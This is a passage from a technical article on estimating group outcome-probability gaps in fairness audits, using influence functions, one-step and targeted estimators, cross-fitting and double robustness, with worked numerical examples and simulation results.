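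The derivation does not require exactly two groups or a yes-or-no outcome, two restrictions that Asemota and Hooker listed in 2025 as limits of their estimators. With several groups, each group's mean has its own φ_1, with that group's indicator, probability and share in place of g, π and p_1. With a numerical outcome of finite variance, such as the amount a borrower fails to repay, D(x) becomes the average outcome at features x. The same steps give the equal-opportunity version if membership of group 1 and a positive outcome together replace G = 1.

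### Why the point-mass argument is not a proof for continuous features

Suppose X is income, measured so finely that no two people share a value. The share f(x*) is then zero, so the slope of D at x* involves a division by zero. Cancelling f(x*) against itself hides this problem.

If we take the mixture literally, the copies are the only people with income x*. The outcome probability there jumps to y* for any positive t, however small, and D stays the same at every other income. The numerator becomes (1 − t)a + t·g*·y*, and the slope of the group 1 mean comes out as

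g(y − Ψ_1)/p_1.

This expression doesn't contain π, and it gives people outside group 1 no influence. Its mean is E[κ(X)]/p_1, which is zero only if that covariance term vanishes. A literal point mass at a new income provides no information about people with similar incomes.

To fix this, Hines and colleagues use a method from Ichimura and Newey. They spread the copies over a narrow band of incomes around x*, differentiate with respect to t while holding the band's width fixed, and only then let the band shrink. In this order, the extra records mix with those already in the band, and the derivation gives the correct formula.

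A direct proof uses a general path instead, with probabilities p(o)(1 + t·s(o)) for a bounded score s of mean zero. Along this path,

D_t(x) = E[Y(1 + t·s(O)) | X=x] / E[1 + t·s(O) | X=x],

and the quotient rule gives

D′(x) = E[(Y − D(X))·s(O) | X=x].

The path only reweights people who already exist, so no feature value gains an isolated lump of probability and no density appears in a denominator. The slopes of a and b are

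a′ = E[{G·D(X) + π(X)(Y − D(X))}·s(O)] and b′ = E[G·s(O)].

Putting the derivatives of the numerator and denominator into the quotient rule gives E[φ_1(O)·s(O)] as the slope of the group 1 mean, which is the defining property of an influence function. φ_1 has mean zero because Y − D(X) averages to zero at each feature value and D(X) − Ψ_1 averages to zero within group 1. It has finite variance because every quantity in it is bounded and p_1 is positive. With no restriction on the population, there is only one influence function, so φ_1 is the efficient one. The same argument applies to group 0 and therefore to the gap.

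The proof works for the average of D but would fail for D at a single income, where the variance is infinite, as it was for people aged exactly 40.

### The weight α(x)

The factor on the outcome residual deserves a name:

α(x) = π(x)/p_1 − (1 − π(x))/p_0.

It also turns the gap into a single average. Since E[D(X) | G=1] = E[π(X)D(X)]/p_1, and likewise for group 0,

outcome-probability gap = E[α(X)·D(X)].

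The gap is a linear functional of D, so adding two functions adds their gaps, and doubling a function doubles its gap. If small functions also have small gaps, then by the Riesz representation theorem exactly one weight α makes the gap equal to E[α(X)·D(X)]. Statisticians call this weight the gap's Riesz representer. It depends only on how the groups differ in their features, so the same α gives the fixed-rule gap as E[α(X)·h(X)].

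By Bayes' rule, π(x)/p_1 is the frequency of features x in group 1 divided by their frequency in the whole population. If f_1 and f_0 are the two groups' feature distributions, then

α(x) = (f_1(x) − f_0(x)) / f(x).

*A Riesz Representer Perspective on Targeted Learning* (Balkus, Testa and Hejazi, 2026) describes such a weight as a change of measure, which lets an auditor average over one distribution while sampling from another. *Outcome-adapted Automatic Debiased Machine Learning* (Waagepetersen, Risom and colleagues, 2026) gives the same expression as the weight for an average policy effect, the change in mean outcome when the feature distribution moves from f_0 to f_1.

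The weight α determines how much errors in D affect the gap. In the small population, α is 1.2 at X = 1 and −1.2 at X = 0. A model that overestimates D(1) by 0.05 overestimates the gap by 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.05 = 0.03. A model that overestimates D by 0.05 everywhere gets the gap right, because α averages to zero. Errors also don't affect the gap at feature values that are equally common in both groups, where π(x) = p_1.

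Two extreme populations make the formula easier to read. If features carry no information about group, α is zero everywhere and the outcome term disappears from the gap, since any D would give both groups the same mean. If features determine group completely, α equals 1/p_1 for group 1 and −1/p_0 for group 0. The influence function then becomes

g(y − Ψ_1)/p_1 − (1 − g)(y − Ψ_0)/p_0,

which is the influence function of the raw outcome gap. This makes sense, because at each feature value D is then the outcome rate of a single group.

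### No overlap requirement

The formula divides by the group shares p_1 and p_0 but not by π(x). The weight always lies between −1/p_0 and 1/p_1, so an audit doesn't need members of both groups at every feature value.

Methods from causal inference usually need both treated and untreated people at the same covariate values. Waagepetersen and colleagues give the weight for an average treatment effect as 1/π for treated people and −1/(1 − π) for untreated people, where π is the probability of treatment given a person's covariates. A treated person with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 100. The covariate-adjusted gap has weights of the same form because it compares the two groups' outcome rates at the same features, so it needs both groups there. The outcome-probability gap needs only D(x), which exists wherever anyone has features x.

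The difference matters in the Adult-Income dataset, a standard fairness benchmark that Asemota and Hooker analysed with sex as the group. They noted that the relationship category "Husband" implies that the person is male. At that value π(x) is 1, so the treatment-effect weight for women would be undefined, while α is 1/p_1. The 2026 revision assumes that π(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1, although the derivation requires only that both groups have positive shares.

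### All eight kinds of people

The small population has eight kinds of people, and we can compute the influence value for each by hand using p_1 = p_0 = 0.5, Ψ_1 = 0.62 and Ψ_0 = 0.38. The last column gives the value for the raw outcome gap, g(y − 0.62)/0.5 − (1 − g)(y − 0.38)/0.5.

| x | g | y | Share of population | Outcome term | Membership term | Influence value | Value for the raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
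| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.12 | −0.84 | 0.16 | −0.68 | −1.24 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.36 | −0.64 | −0.28 | −1.24 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | −0.84 | −0.64 | −1.48 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 | −0.84 | −0.64 | −1.48 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.36 | −0.64 | −0.28 | −1.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.12 | −0.84 | 0.16 | −0.68 | −1.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

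Each influence value appears twice because the population is symmetric. The average of the values, weighted by population shares, is 0.2912 − 0.1632 − 0.0392 − 0.0888 = 0, as it should be.

The fourth row describes someone in group 0 with X = 1 and a negative outcome. More such people would widen the raw gap by lowering group 0's observed outcome rate, but they would narrow the outcome-probability gap. Their outcomes would lower D(1), which mostly affects group 1, and their presence would raise the share of group 0 with the favourable feature value. In the university example, this person is a rejected group 0 applicant whose file resembles those of most group 1 applicants.

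The last two columns provide an independent check on the derivation. The outcome-probability gap equals the raw gap minus E[κ(X)]/(p_1 p_0), so its influence function equals the raw gap's influence function minus the covariance term's. Since κ is zero in this population, the covariance term's influence function reduces to (g − π(x))(y − D(x))/(p_1 p_0). For the fourth row this is (−0.8 × −0.7)/0.25 = 2.24, and 0.76 − 2.24 = −1.48. The other seven rows also agree.

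### The general formula, and a trap with group shares

Many estimands average an expression that is linear in an unknown regression function. For these, Balkus and colleagues give a general formula, which they credit to earlier work by Hirshberg and Wager and by Chernozhukov and colleagues. The influence value is the expression evaluated at the record, plus the weight times the outcome residual, minus the estimand. Applied to a = E[G·D(X)], whose weight is π(x), the formula gives

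g·D(x) + π(x)(y − D(x)) − a,

which is the slope a′ from the hand derivation.

The formula assumes that the expression contains no other unknown quantities. An auditor who applies it to the whole gap, treating p_1 and p_0 as known, gets the wrong influence function. In the small population, the value is too high by 1 for every group 1 member and too low by 1 for every group 0 member. These errors average to zero, so checking the mean won't reveal them. They add the same unnecessary noise that appears in the fixed-rule gap when an auditor divides by known shares instead of observed ones. An auditor can avoid the error by applying the general formula to the numerator and the quotient rule to the rest.

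Chen, Cheng and Fang (2026), in *Debiased Machine Learning*, work with estimands that solve an equation, which avoids the problem. The group 1 mean is the number θ that solves E[G(D(X) − θ)] = 0, an equation with no group share in it. Adding their correction for the error in D gives

G(D(X) − θ) + π(X)(Y − D(X)),

which at θ = Ψ_1 is the numerator of φ_1.

### What software can derive

Deriving an influence function by hand has long been specialist work, and several groups have tried to automate it. The oldest approach is a numerical version of the point-mass method. Luedtke (2024) recounts in *Simplifying debiased inference via automatic differentiation and probabilistic programming* that Frangakis and colleagues proposed in 2015 to change the distribution by a small step and measure how much the estimand changes. Later versions spread the added mass over a narrow band to handle continuous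 data, so the user must choose both a step size and a bandwidth. The step should be an order of magnitude smaller than the bandwidth, for the same reason that the band must keep its width while t goes to zero, but a step that is too small makes the arithmetic unstable.

Luedtke's own method, called dimple, replaces the small steps with automatic differentiation, the technique that computes gradients for neural networks. The user writes the estimand in code as a chain of basic operations, and each operation comes with its own derivative rule. For the group 1 mean the chain would be D = E[Y | X], then a = E[G·D(X)], then b = E[G], then a/b. The algorithm works backward through the chain:

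1. The ratio passes a factor of 1/p_1 to a and −Ψ_1/p_1 to b.
2. The average a contributes (g·D(x) − a)/p_1 to the influence function and passes the weight π(x)/p_1 to D.
3. The average b contributes −Ψ_1(g − p_1)/p_1.
4. The conditional mean D multiplies the weight it received by the residual, which contributes π(x)(y − D(x))/p_1.

The contributions add up to φ_1. D depends only on the features, so in the backward pass the algorithm replaces group membership with its average at each feature value. The formula therefore contains π(x) and not g.

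Dimple also uses the chain to determine which functions it has to estimate. Its Python package, pydimple, fits them with standard machine learning tools and returns an estimate, a standard error and a confidence interval. In Luedtke's simulations, the intervals' coverage was close to nominal with 1,000 or more records. Luedtke describes the package as a proof of concept, and it handles only estimands that a user can build from operations in its library.

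*Automated Efficient Estimation using Monte Carlo Efficient Influence Functions*, by Agrawal, Witty and colleagues, starts from a parametric model, which may have very many parameters. Its efficient influence function is the product of the gradient of the estimand with respect to the parameters, the inverse of the Fisher information matrix (which measures how precisely data determine the parameters), and the gradient of the record's log-likelihood. Agrawal and colleagues estimate the first two factors by simulating data from the fitted model. They prove that the number of simulated records must grow roughly in proportion to p log p, where p is the number of parameters, for the approximation to be accurate.

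A model with a free probability for each of the eight kinds of people would reproduce the influence values in the table. A logistic regression for Y restricts the possible populations, so the method returns the influence function that would be efficient if the regression were correct. If the true D has a different shape, the correction can miss part of the error in the gap, and the output does not show this.

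Automatic debiased machine learning keeps the general formula but learns the weight from data, without the user having to write down what α is. Waagepetersen and colleagues explain the idea, which Chernozhukov and colleagues developed. The best candidate weight w minimises the average squared distance E[(w(X) − α(X))²]. Expanding the square leaves E[w(X)²] − 2E[α(X)w(X)] and a constant. The unknown α appears only in E[α(X)w(X)], which is the gap in w between the groups, and the data can estimate that directly. For the group gap, the auditor therefore minimises

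(average of w² over everyone) − 2 × (average of w in group 1 − average of w in group 0).

In the small population, the gap in w is 0.6 × (w(1) − w(0)), and the minimum is at w(1) = 1.2 and w(0) = −1.2, the exact values of α. The calculation uses no outcomes and no model of π(x).

This avoids dividing by small estimated probabilities, which is a large advantage for treatment effects but not here, because the formula for α doesn't divide by π(x). An auditor can just as well fit an ordinary classifier that predicts group from features and put its probabilities into the formula.

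Chen and colleagues point out that the "automatic" approach still requires the user to know the form of the equation that defines the estimand and the form of the correction for the unknown function. For a conditional mean, the correction is a weight times the residual, so this requirement is easy to meet in an audit of the outcome-probability gap. Chen and colleagues regard such corrections as a way to remove bias, not as a way to derive efficient influence functions.

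The efficient influence function for this estimand can be derived by hand in less than a page, and software is most useful for checking the algebra. Automation saves more work when an estimand nests several unknown functions. RieszCML, an open-source package by Balkus and colleagues, is designed for such estimands, including those with treatments that vary over time or effects that pass through intermediate variables.

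## Building the one-step estimator

An auditor can get the plug-in estimate of the outcome-probability gap by fitting a model for D and comparing its average predictions across groups. The auditor can then use the efficient influence function to calculate part of this estimate's error from the data and correct for it.

### The four parts of the plug-in error

Suppose the auditor fits D and π on one set of records and then evaluates them on a separate sample. Write φ̂ for the influence function with the fitted functions in place of the true ones, avg[·] for an average over the evaluation sample, and E[·] for an average over the whole population with the fitted functions held fixed. In the 2026 revision of the paper on data fairness, Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker split the error of the plug-in estimate into four parts:

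plug-in estimate − true gap = avg[φ] − avg[φ̂] + (avg[φ̂ − φ] − E[φ̂ − φ]) + R.

Since E[φ] is zero, the terms before R sum to −E[φ̂], which is the first-order effect of the errors in the fitted functions. R is the remainder.

The leading average, avg[φ], reflects chance in who entered the evaluation sample, and no method removes it. By the central limit theorem, it is approximately normal with variance Var(φ)/n, which lets us construct a confidence interval.

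The plug-in bias, −avg[φ̂], depends only on the data and the fitted functions, so the auditor can compute it. Adding avg[φ̂] to the plug-in estimate cancels it exactly, and the result is the one-step estimator. Kennedy compares the method to Newton's method for solving equations, which starts from a guess and uses the slope there to move towards the answer. For the outcome-probability gap, the membership terms of φ̂ average to zero because they subtract each group's own average prediction. Only the weighted residuals remain:

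one-step estimate = plug-in gap + avg[α̂(X)·(Y − D̂(X))],

where α̂ is the weight π̂(x)/p_1 − (1 − π̂(x))/p_0, computed with the group shares in the evaluation sample.

This bias can be large even when the model predicts well. Machine learning methods often make individual predictions more accurate by pulling uncertain probabilities towards the average. Kennedy points out that the bias of a plug-in average is the average bias of the predictions, which for a flexible model typically shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. As the sample grows, the bias therefore grows relative to the standard error, and the confidence intervals become less reliable.

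The third part, the empirical-process term, is the difference between the sample average and the population average of φ̂ − φ. If the auditor fitted the functions on other records, this is the chance error in an average of n independent values, and its variance is at most E[(φ̂ − φ)²]/n. It becomes negligible relative to the leading average as the fitted functions approach the true ones. The term may be small even when the fit is poor. In the small population, if the fitted D is 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.7 and 0.3, the term is typically a quarter of the size of the leading average.

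The procedure does not remove the remainder, which for this gap is a product of the errors in D̂ and π̂, so the auditor has to rely on the remainder being small.

### The algorithm

The auditor needs records that contain features, group and outcome, and a learning method that returns probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions.

1. Divide the records at random into K parts of about equal size, called folds, and set one fold aside.
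2. On the remaining records, fit D̂ by predicting Y from X, with both groups pooled and G left out of the inputs. Fit π̂ by predicting G from X.
3. For each person in the held-out fold, compute D̂(x), π̂(x) and the residual y − D̂(x).
4. Average D̂(x) over the held-out members of each group. The difference between the two averages is the plug-in gap.
5. For group 1, multiply everyone's residual by π̂(x), add up the products, divide by the number of held-out group 1 members, and add the result to the group's average. For group 0, do the same with 1 − π̂(x) and the number of group 0 members. The difference between the corrected averages, Ψ̂_1 − Ψ̂_0, is the one-step estimate.
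6. Compute each held-out person's influence value, α̂(x)(y − D̂(x)) + g(D̂(x) − Ψ̂_1)/p̂_1 − (1 − g)(D̂(x) − Ψ̂_0)/p̂_0, where p̂_1 and p̂_0 are the group shares in the fold.
7. Divide the sample variance of these values by the number of held-out people and take the square root to get the standard error. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 6 with each of the other folds held out. Average the K estimates, weighted by fold size, and compute one standard error from the influence values of all n people.

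The influence values in step 6 average to exactly zero within each fold, which is a useful check on the code. An audit that already has a separate training set can stop after step 7.

Step 4 fails if a fold contains no members of a group. If 10 of 200 records come from group 1 and there are ten folds, each fold has about a one in three chance of containing no records from that group. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026) uses a pooled version of cross-fitting that avoids this problem. In an audit, pooling means collecting the held-out predictions from every fold and applying steps 4 to 7 once, with group counts from the whole sample.

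### The correction on a known population

In the small population, π is 0.8 at X = 1 and 0.2 at X = 0, D is 0.7 and 0.3, and the true gap is 0.24. Suppose a model has pulled its predictions halfway to the overall rate of 0.5, so that D̂ is 0.6 and 0.4. The plug-in group means are

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 and 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44,

and the plug-in gap is 0.12, half the true value.

The residuals reveal the problem. People with X = 1 have positive outcomes 10 percentage points more often than the model predicts, and people with X = 0 have them 10 points less often. With the true π, the weight α is 1.2 at X = 1 and −1.2 at X = 0, so the average weighted residual is

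0.5 × 1.2 × 0.10 + 0.5 × (−1.2) × (−0.10) = 0.12.

Adding the correction to the plug-in gap gives the true gap, 0.24, even though the model's individual predictions are as wrong as before.

Suppose the fitted π is also too close to 0.5, at 0.7 and 0.3. The weights shrink to 0.8 and −0.8, the correction is only 0.08, and the estimate is 0.20, which is too low by the remainder, 0.04.

The table shows what an auditor would report from 1,000 evaluation records whose proportions exactly match the population's. D̂ takes the values 0.6 and 0.4 throughout.

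| Method | Fitted π at X = 1 and X = 0 | Estimated gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, treating the model as fixed | not used | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.11 to 0.13 |
| One-step | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.018 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| One-step | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.013 | 0.18 to 0.22 |

The plug-in interval is the narrowest and the furthest from the true value of 0.24. The last interval is closer but still misses it, because the standard error measures chance variation and not the remainder.

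The shrinkage in this example is realistic. When Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker fitted boosted decision trees to simulated data, the uncorrected estimates understated the population gap on average, and the one-step correction removed much of the bias.

### Adding the average and solving the equation

Instead of adding the average influence value to a starting estimate, an auditor can look for the group mean that makes the average influence value zero. For group 1, the equation is

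avg[π̂(X)(Y − D̂(X)) + G(D̂(X) − Ψ_1)] = 0.

Its solution, T, is the sum of π̂(X)(Y − D̂(X)) + G·D̂(X) over the evaluation sample, divided by the number of group 1 members. This is the corrected average in step 5.

To compare the two methods, start the one-step estimator from any value m and let q be the group share used in the influence function. At Ψ_1 = m the left side of the equation equals p̂_1(T − m), where p̂_1 is the group's share of the evaluation sample. The one-step estimate is therefore

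m + (p̂_1/q)(T − m).

If q is the evaluation share, the ratio of the evaluation share to q is one, m cancels, and both methods give T. If q comes from the training sample or a census, they differ slightly. With T = 0.62, m = 0.56, an evaluation share of 0.52 and q = 0.50, the one-step estimate is 0.6224. Solving the equation still gives 0.62, because dividing both sides by q doesn't change the solution. The one-step error grows as the starting value m moves away from T. Starting from zero gives 0.645, the same error as dividing a group's total by its expected size instead of its observed size.

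The two methods don't always agree so closely. Hines and colleagues give the example of the average height of a probability density. Solving the equation gives an estimate that can never be negative, while the one-step estimate can be. However, if the density was fitted on separate data, the bias of the equation's solution is proportional to the error in the fitted density, while the bias of the one-step estimate is proportional to the square of that error. So making the average influence value zero doesn't guarantee a good estimator.

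### Updating the fitted probabilities instead

Targeted maximum likelihood, which van der Laan and Rubin introduced in 2006, corrects the model instead of the final estimate. It adjusts D̂ until the weighted residuals average to zero. The plug-in estimate from the adjusted model then needs no correction.

Ross, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing targeted minimum loss/maximum likelihood estimators*, explain how ordinary regression software can do this. Fitting a logistic regression by maximum likelihood makes the residuals sum to zero, both on their own and after multiplication by any input. For the group gap, the auditor can therefore use the update

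logit D*(x) = logit D̂(x) + a + b·π̂(x),

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). A logistic regression of Y on π̂(x) in the evaluation sample, with logit D̂(x) as a fixed starting term, chooses a and b. The residuals Y − D* then sum to zero with weight π̂ and with weight 1 − π̂, so the corrections for both groups vanish. The estimated gap is the difference between the groups' averages of D*.

In the small population, the update turns 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.7 and 0.3, which gives a gap of 0.24. The result is the same even when the fitted π is 0.7 and 0.3, where the one-step estimate was 0.20. The update does better here because X has only two values, so two adjustable numbers can match the outcome rates exactly. With more varied features, the update can leave errors in D*, which bring back a remainder.

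Ross and colleagues recommend the logistic form because it keeps every updated probability, and therefore every estimated group rate, between 0 and 1. A one-step estimate can fall outside that range. Suppose an audit evaluates 1,000 people, 50 of them in group 1, and the features don't help predict group membership, so π̂ is 0.05 for everyone. The model predicts 30 positive outcomes but only 15 occur, and its average prediction among the 50 group members is 0.01. The correction for group 1 is 0.05 × (−15)/50 = −0.015, so the estimated rate is 0.01 − 0.015 = −0.005.

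Impossible values like this are most likely for rare outcomes in small groups. If one of the two estimated rates is negative, the gap between them can still look unremarkable, but their ratio makes no sense. Staying within the possible range also matters for estimands that cannot be negative, such as conditional mutual information, a measure of dependence for which Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker use a targeted estimator. When both rates are well away from 0 and 1, these limits make little difference, and the one-step estimator is simpler.

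The two estimators have the same large-sample distribution under the usual conditions. Ross and colleagues argue that the bounds make the targeted version perform better in small samples. *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) adds that one-step estimators are sensitive to probabilities near zero. This is a concern for causal effects but less so for this gap, whose weights divide only by the group shares.

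Targeting uses the evaluation outcomes to adjust D̂, so D* is no longer independent of the evaluation sample and the simple argument about the empirical-process term doesn't apply. The risk of overfitting is small because only two numbers are adjusted, but the proof needs an extra step. *One-step TMLE for weighted average treatment effects* (2026) uses "one-step" in a different sense from the algorithm above, to describe a targeted estimator that reaches its solution along one continuous path.

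### Why the models need separate data

Fitting D̂ and evaluating it on the same records uses each outcome twice, which Kennedy calls "double-dipping". A flexible model partly memorises its training outcomes, so its residuals on those records are too small. According to *DR-Learners for Generalizing CATEs from a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026), they may then fail to correct the bias.

In a fairness audit, memorisation pushes the estimate towards the raw outcome gap. If D̂ reproduces every outcome, the residuals and the correction are zero, and the group averages of D̂ are the observed outcome rates. If π̂ reproduces every group label, the corrected average for group 1 becomes the sum of G(Y − D̂) + G·D̂ divided by the number of members of group 1, which equals the observed rate for any D̂.

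In the lending policy from the first section, the outcome-probability gap is 0.184 and the raw gap is 0.10. Suppose the lender's files also contain an application number that is unrelated to anything else. The true gaps stay the same, but a model can now use the number to memorise each applicant's decision. The estimate would then be 0.10, and a larger sample would reduce its variance but not its bias. Partial memorisation has a proportionate effect. If each fitted probability lies 30% of the way from the true D to the observed outcome, and π̂ is accurate, the estimate is about 0.159.

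When group and outcome are independent given the features, the two gaps are equal and memorisation doesn't bias the estimate in this way. It still makes the estimate less precise, raising the variance of the influence values from 0.40 to 0.94 in the small population.

The older remedy was to use only simple models, such as a regression with a few inputs, for which theory bounds the overfitting. Kennedy notes that this may rule out common methods such as random forests and the lasso. Sample splitting requires only that the fitted influence function approach the true one. But it doesn't remove the plug-in bias, as Hines and colleagues emphasise. The plug-in gap of 0.12 came from a model fixed before the evaluation, and only the residual correction repaired it.

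### Splits, folds and random seeds

A single split leaves much of the data out of the evaluation. In their analysis of the Adult-Income data, Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker trained on 60% of 49,531 records and evaluated on the other 19,813. Cross-fitting would have given every record an influence value and, if those values were equally variable, narrowed the interval by a little over a third. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) compares four procedures and finds that a single split has the largest variance and cross-fitting achieves the smallest.

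Two folds are enough for the theory, but each model then trains on only half the records. Five folds raise that to 80% and ten to 90%, but require fitting more models. Hines and colleagues warn that training on fewer records can add some bias in small samples. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* uses ten folds for 200 records and five for samples of 1,000 to 5,000.

The estimate also depends on the random split. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) repeated the split 100 times on 5,735 records. With double cross-fitting, which fits the two nuisance functions on different parts of the data, estimates of a risk difference varied by about 0.003 to 0.004. A shift of that size could change the verdict if an interval ends near zero or near a tolerance. The paper recommends fixing the number of repetitions in advance and reporting the median estimate, since one unusual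 split can distort a mean. In an audit, a fixed plan also stops an institution from trying random seeds until it finds a favourable gap.

*Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) notes that holding out one record at a time removes the randomness of the split but not the randomness inside learners such as random forests.

Coding mistakes can undo the separation without producing an error message. *crossfit* (2026), which describes an R package, lists data leakage and accidental reuse of training records among the common faults. The auditor should choose tuning settings within each training portion and keep copies of the same record in one fold, since a model can memorise the outcome from one copy and reproduce it for another.

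## How errors in the fitted models affect the estimate

The one-step correction removes all of the plug-in bias except the remainder. For the outcome-probability gap, the remainder can be written exactly, so we can work out which errors in D̂ and π̂ affect the estimate and which cancel.

### The remainder is a product of two errors

Suppose the auditor has fitted D̂ and π̂ on separate records, so that both are fixed functions during the evaluation. The corrected average for group 1 is a ratio. Its numerator is the sample average of π̂(X)(Y − D̂(X)) + G·D̂(X), and its denominator is the group's share of the sample. At any feature value, Y averages D and G averages π, so the population average of the numerator is

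E[π̂(D − D̂) + πD̂] = E[πD] − E[(π̂ − π)(D̂ − D)].

Multiplying out the last product confirms the equality. Write C for E[(π̂ − π)(D̂ − D)], the average product of the two errors. Since E[πD]/p_1 is the true group mean Ψ_1, a large evaluation sample gives an estimate close to

Ψ_1 − C/p_1.

Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker prove that in a finite sample the bias differs from −C/p_1 only by a term of order 1/n, which is much smaller than the standard error. This difference arises because the estimator divides by the observed group share rather than the true one.

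For group 0 the weight is 1 − π̂, whose error has the opposite sign, so the estimate approaches Ψ_0 + C/p_0. The two group means therefore move in opposite directions, and the error in the gap is

−C/p_1 − C/p_0 = −C/(p_1 p_0).

In the small population, the fitted D is 0.6 at X = 1 and 0.4 at X = 0, instead of 0.7 and 0.3, and the fitted π is 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. Both errors are −0.1 at X = 1 and 0.1 at X = 0, so their product is 0.01 everywhere and C = 0.01. The group means are then 0.60 and 0.40 instead of 0.62 and 0.38, so the gap is 0.20 instead of 0.24.

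This pattern is typical of models that pull their predictions towards the average. The weight α(x) equals (π(x) − p_1)/(p_1 p_0), so the true gap is the covariance of π(X) and D(X) divided by p_1 p_0. Suppose D̂ moves every outcome probability a fraction a of the way to the overall average, and π̂ does the same with a fraction b. Then C is ab times that covariance. The plug-in estimate is (1 − a) times the true gap, and the one-step estimate is (1 − ab) times it. In the example a is 1/2 and b is 1/3, so the one-step estimate is five sixths of the true gap. If both models shrink their predictions by 10%, the plug-in estimate is 10% too small and the one-step estimate is 1% too small.

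The error in the gap is C divided by p_1 p_0, so for a given C it is larger when one group is small. It is 4C when the groups are equal in size and about 21C when one group makes up 5% of the population.

### One good model is enough for the estimate but not for the interval

If either error is zero, C is zero, however large the other error is. The estimate is therefore consistent if the auditor estimates either D or π consistently, a property called double robustness. For example, D̂ could predict zero for everyone. The group 1 estimate is then the sum of π̂(X)·Y divided by the number of group members, which is nearly the weighting estimator that Chen, Kallus and colleagues studied for lenders that don't record race. It is consistent if π̂ is. If D̂ is consistent instead, the estimate is consistent with any π̂, even one that gives everyone the same probability.

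A confidence interval requires C to shrink faster than 1/√n, because its width reflects chance variation of that order and makes no allowance for C. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, C is at most the root-mean-square error of π̂ times that of D̂, so it is enough for this product to shrink faster than 1/√n. This holds if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), and a faster rate for one model allows a slower rate for the other.

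If π̂ would still be wrong with unlimited data, its error stops shrinking, so C shrinks only as fast as the error in D̂. Even if D̂ is a correctly specified logistic regression, its error is of order 1/√n, the same order as the standard error. The usual interval therefore needs both models to be consistent.

The condition is hard to meet in practice. With 10,000 records from the small population, the efficient standard error is 0.0064. If each model's root-mean-square error is 0.05, the bias in the gap can be as large as 0.05 × 0.05/0.25 = 0.01, which is larger than the standard error. If each is 0.02, the bias is at most 0.0016, which is small compared with the standard error.

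An auditor can't measure these errors directly. The average squared difference between Y and D̂(X) on new data is the squared error of D̂ plus the irreducible noise in Y, and the auditor doesn't know how much of it is noise. Comparing models on held-out data shows which is most accurate but not whether it is accurate enough. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker recommend combining several kinds of learner, with weights based on their held-out predictions, to raise the chance that at least one captures the shape of each function.

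### An experiment with deliberately wrong models

Asemota and Hooker's 2026 revision tests double robustness on a simulated population with five independent, normally distributed features. One feature affects both group and outcome, another affects only the outcome, and the other three affect neither. The true log-odds include both linear and squared terms in the features that matter.

The experiment uses three versions of each nuisance function. The oracle is the true function. The quadratic version is a logistic regression with squared terms, which can match the true function exactly, unlike the linear version, which leaves those terms out. Each row of the table summarises 1,000 replicates of 2,000 evaluation records, and the intervals have a nominal level of 95%. Bias is in percentage points.

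| Outcome model | Group model | Coverage, 500 training records | Bias | Coverage, 10,000 training records | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Oracle | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.951 | 0.03 |
| Oracle | Linear | 0.949 | 0.01 | 0.951 | 0.03 |
| Linear | Oracle | 0.953 | 0.03 | 0.955 | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | Quadratic | 0.917 | −0.01 | 0.950 | 0.03 |
| Quadratic | Linear | 0.903 | 0.02 | 0.950 | 0.03 |
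| Linear | Quadratic | 0.873 | 0.03 | 0.947 | 0.03 |
| Linear | Linear | 0.679 | −1.58 | 0.720 | −1.56 |

The bias column matches the theory. Bias is negligible when at least one model is right and about −1.6 points when both are wrong. Both linear models leave out the same curvature in the shared feature, so their errors are correlated and the product of those errors doesn't average to zero. More training data doesn't remove this bias, because no linear model can fit the curve.

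More evaluation data would lower the intervals' coverage. The coverage of 0.720 is consistent with a bias of about 1.4 standard errors. With 8,000 evaluation records, the standard error would halve, so the same bias would be about 2.8 standard errors and coverage would fall to about 0.21.

Coverage is also too low with 500 training records when both models are correctly specified. The estimates are right on average, but the fitted coefficients vary from one training set to the next, and the interval doesn't account for all of that variation. Among the pairs with at least one correct model, coverage is lowest, at 0.873, when the outcome model is linear and the group model is quadratic.

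Coverage recovers to 0.947 with 10,000 training records because the training set is then five times as large as the evaluation set, so the recovery doesn't show that one wrong model is harmless in other designs. Coverage of 0.873 implies that errors in the fitted models add about 65% to the variance that the interval allows for. If this extra variance is inversely proportional to the size of the training set, it drops to about 3% with 10,000 records, which predicts coverage of 0.946. An auditor who cross-fits uses the same records for training and evaluation, so the extra error and the standard error shrink together and the undercoverage persists in large samples.

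### Flexible models and the size of the training set

Boosted decision trees can fit the curves in this population, but they must learn them from data. Another experiment in the same paper varied the training set from 100 to 10,000 records and kept the evaluation set at 2,000. It used two ensembles, one with at most 100 shallow trees and the other with at most 1,000 deeper trees. Training stopped early when predictions on a validation set stopped improving. The plug-in and one-step estimators used the same outcome predictions, so any difference between them came from the residual correction.

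The shrinkage formula explains why the plug-in gaps from both ensembles were too small on average. The one-step estimator was less biased and approached 95% coverage with less training data, though coverage was still too low at the smallest training sizes. Unlike the linear regressions, the trees improved as the training set grew. Adding records helped more than using a more complex model, and the larger ensemble performed about as well as the smaller one.

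### What better methods could achieve in principle

Substituting the definitions into the one-step estimate and simplifying gives an equation that holds exactly in any sample:

one-step gap = observed raw gap − avg[(G − π̂(X))(Y − D̂(X))]/(p̂_1 p̂_0).

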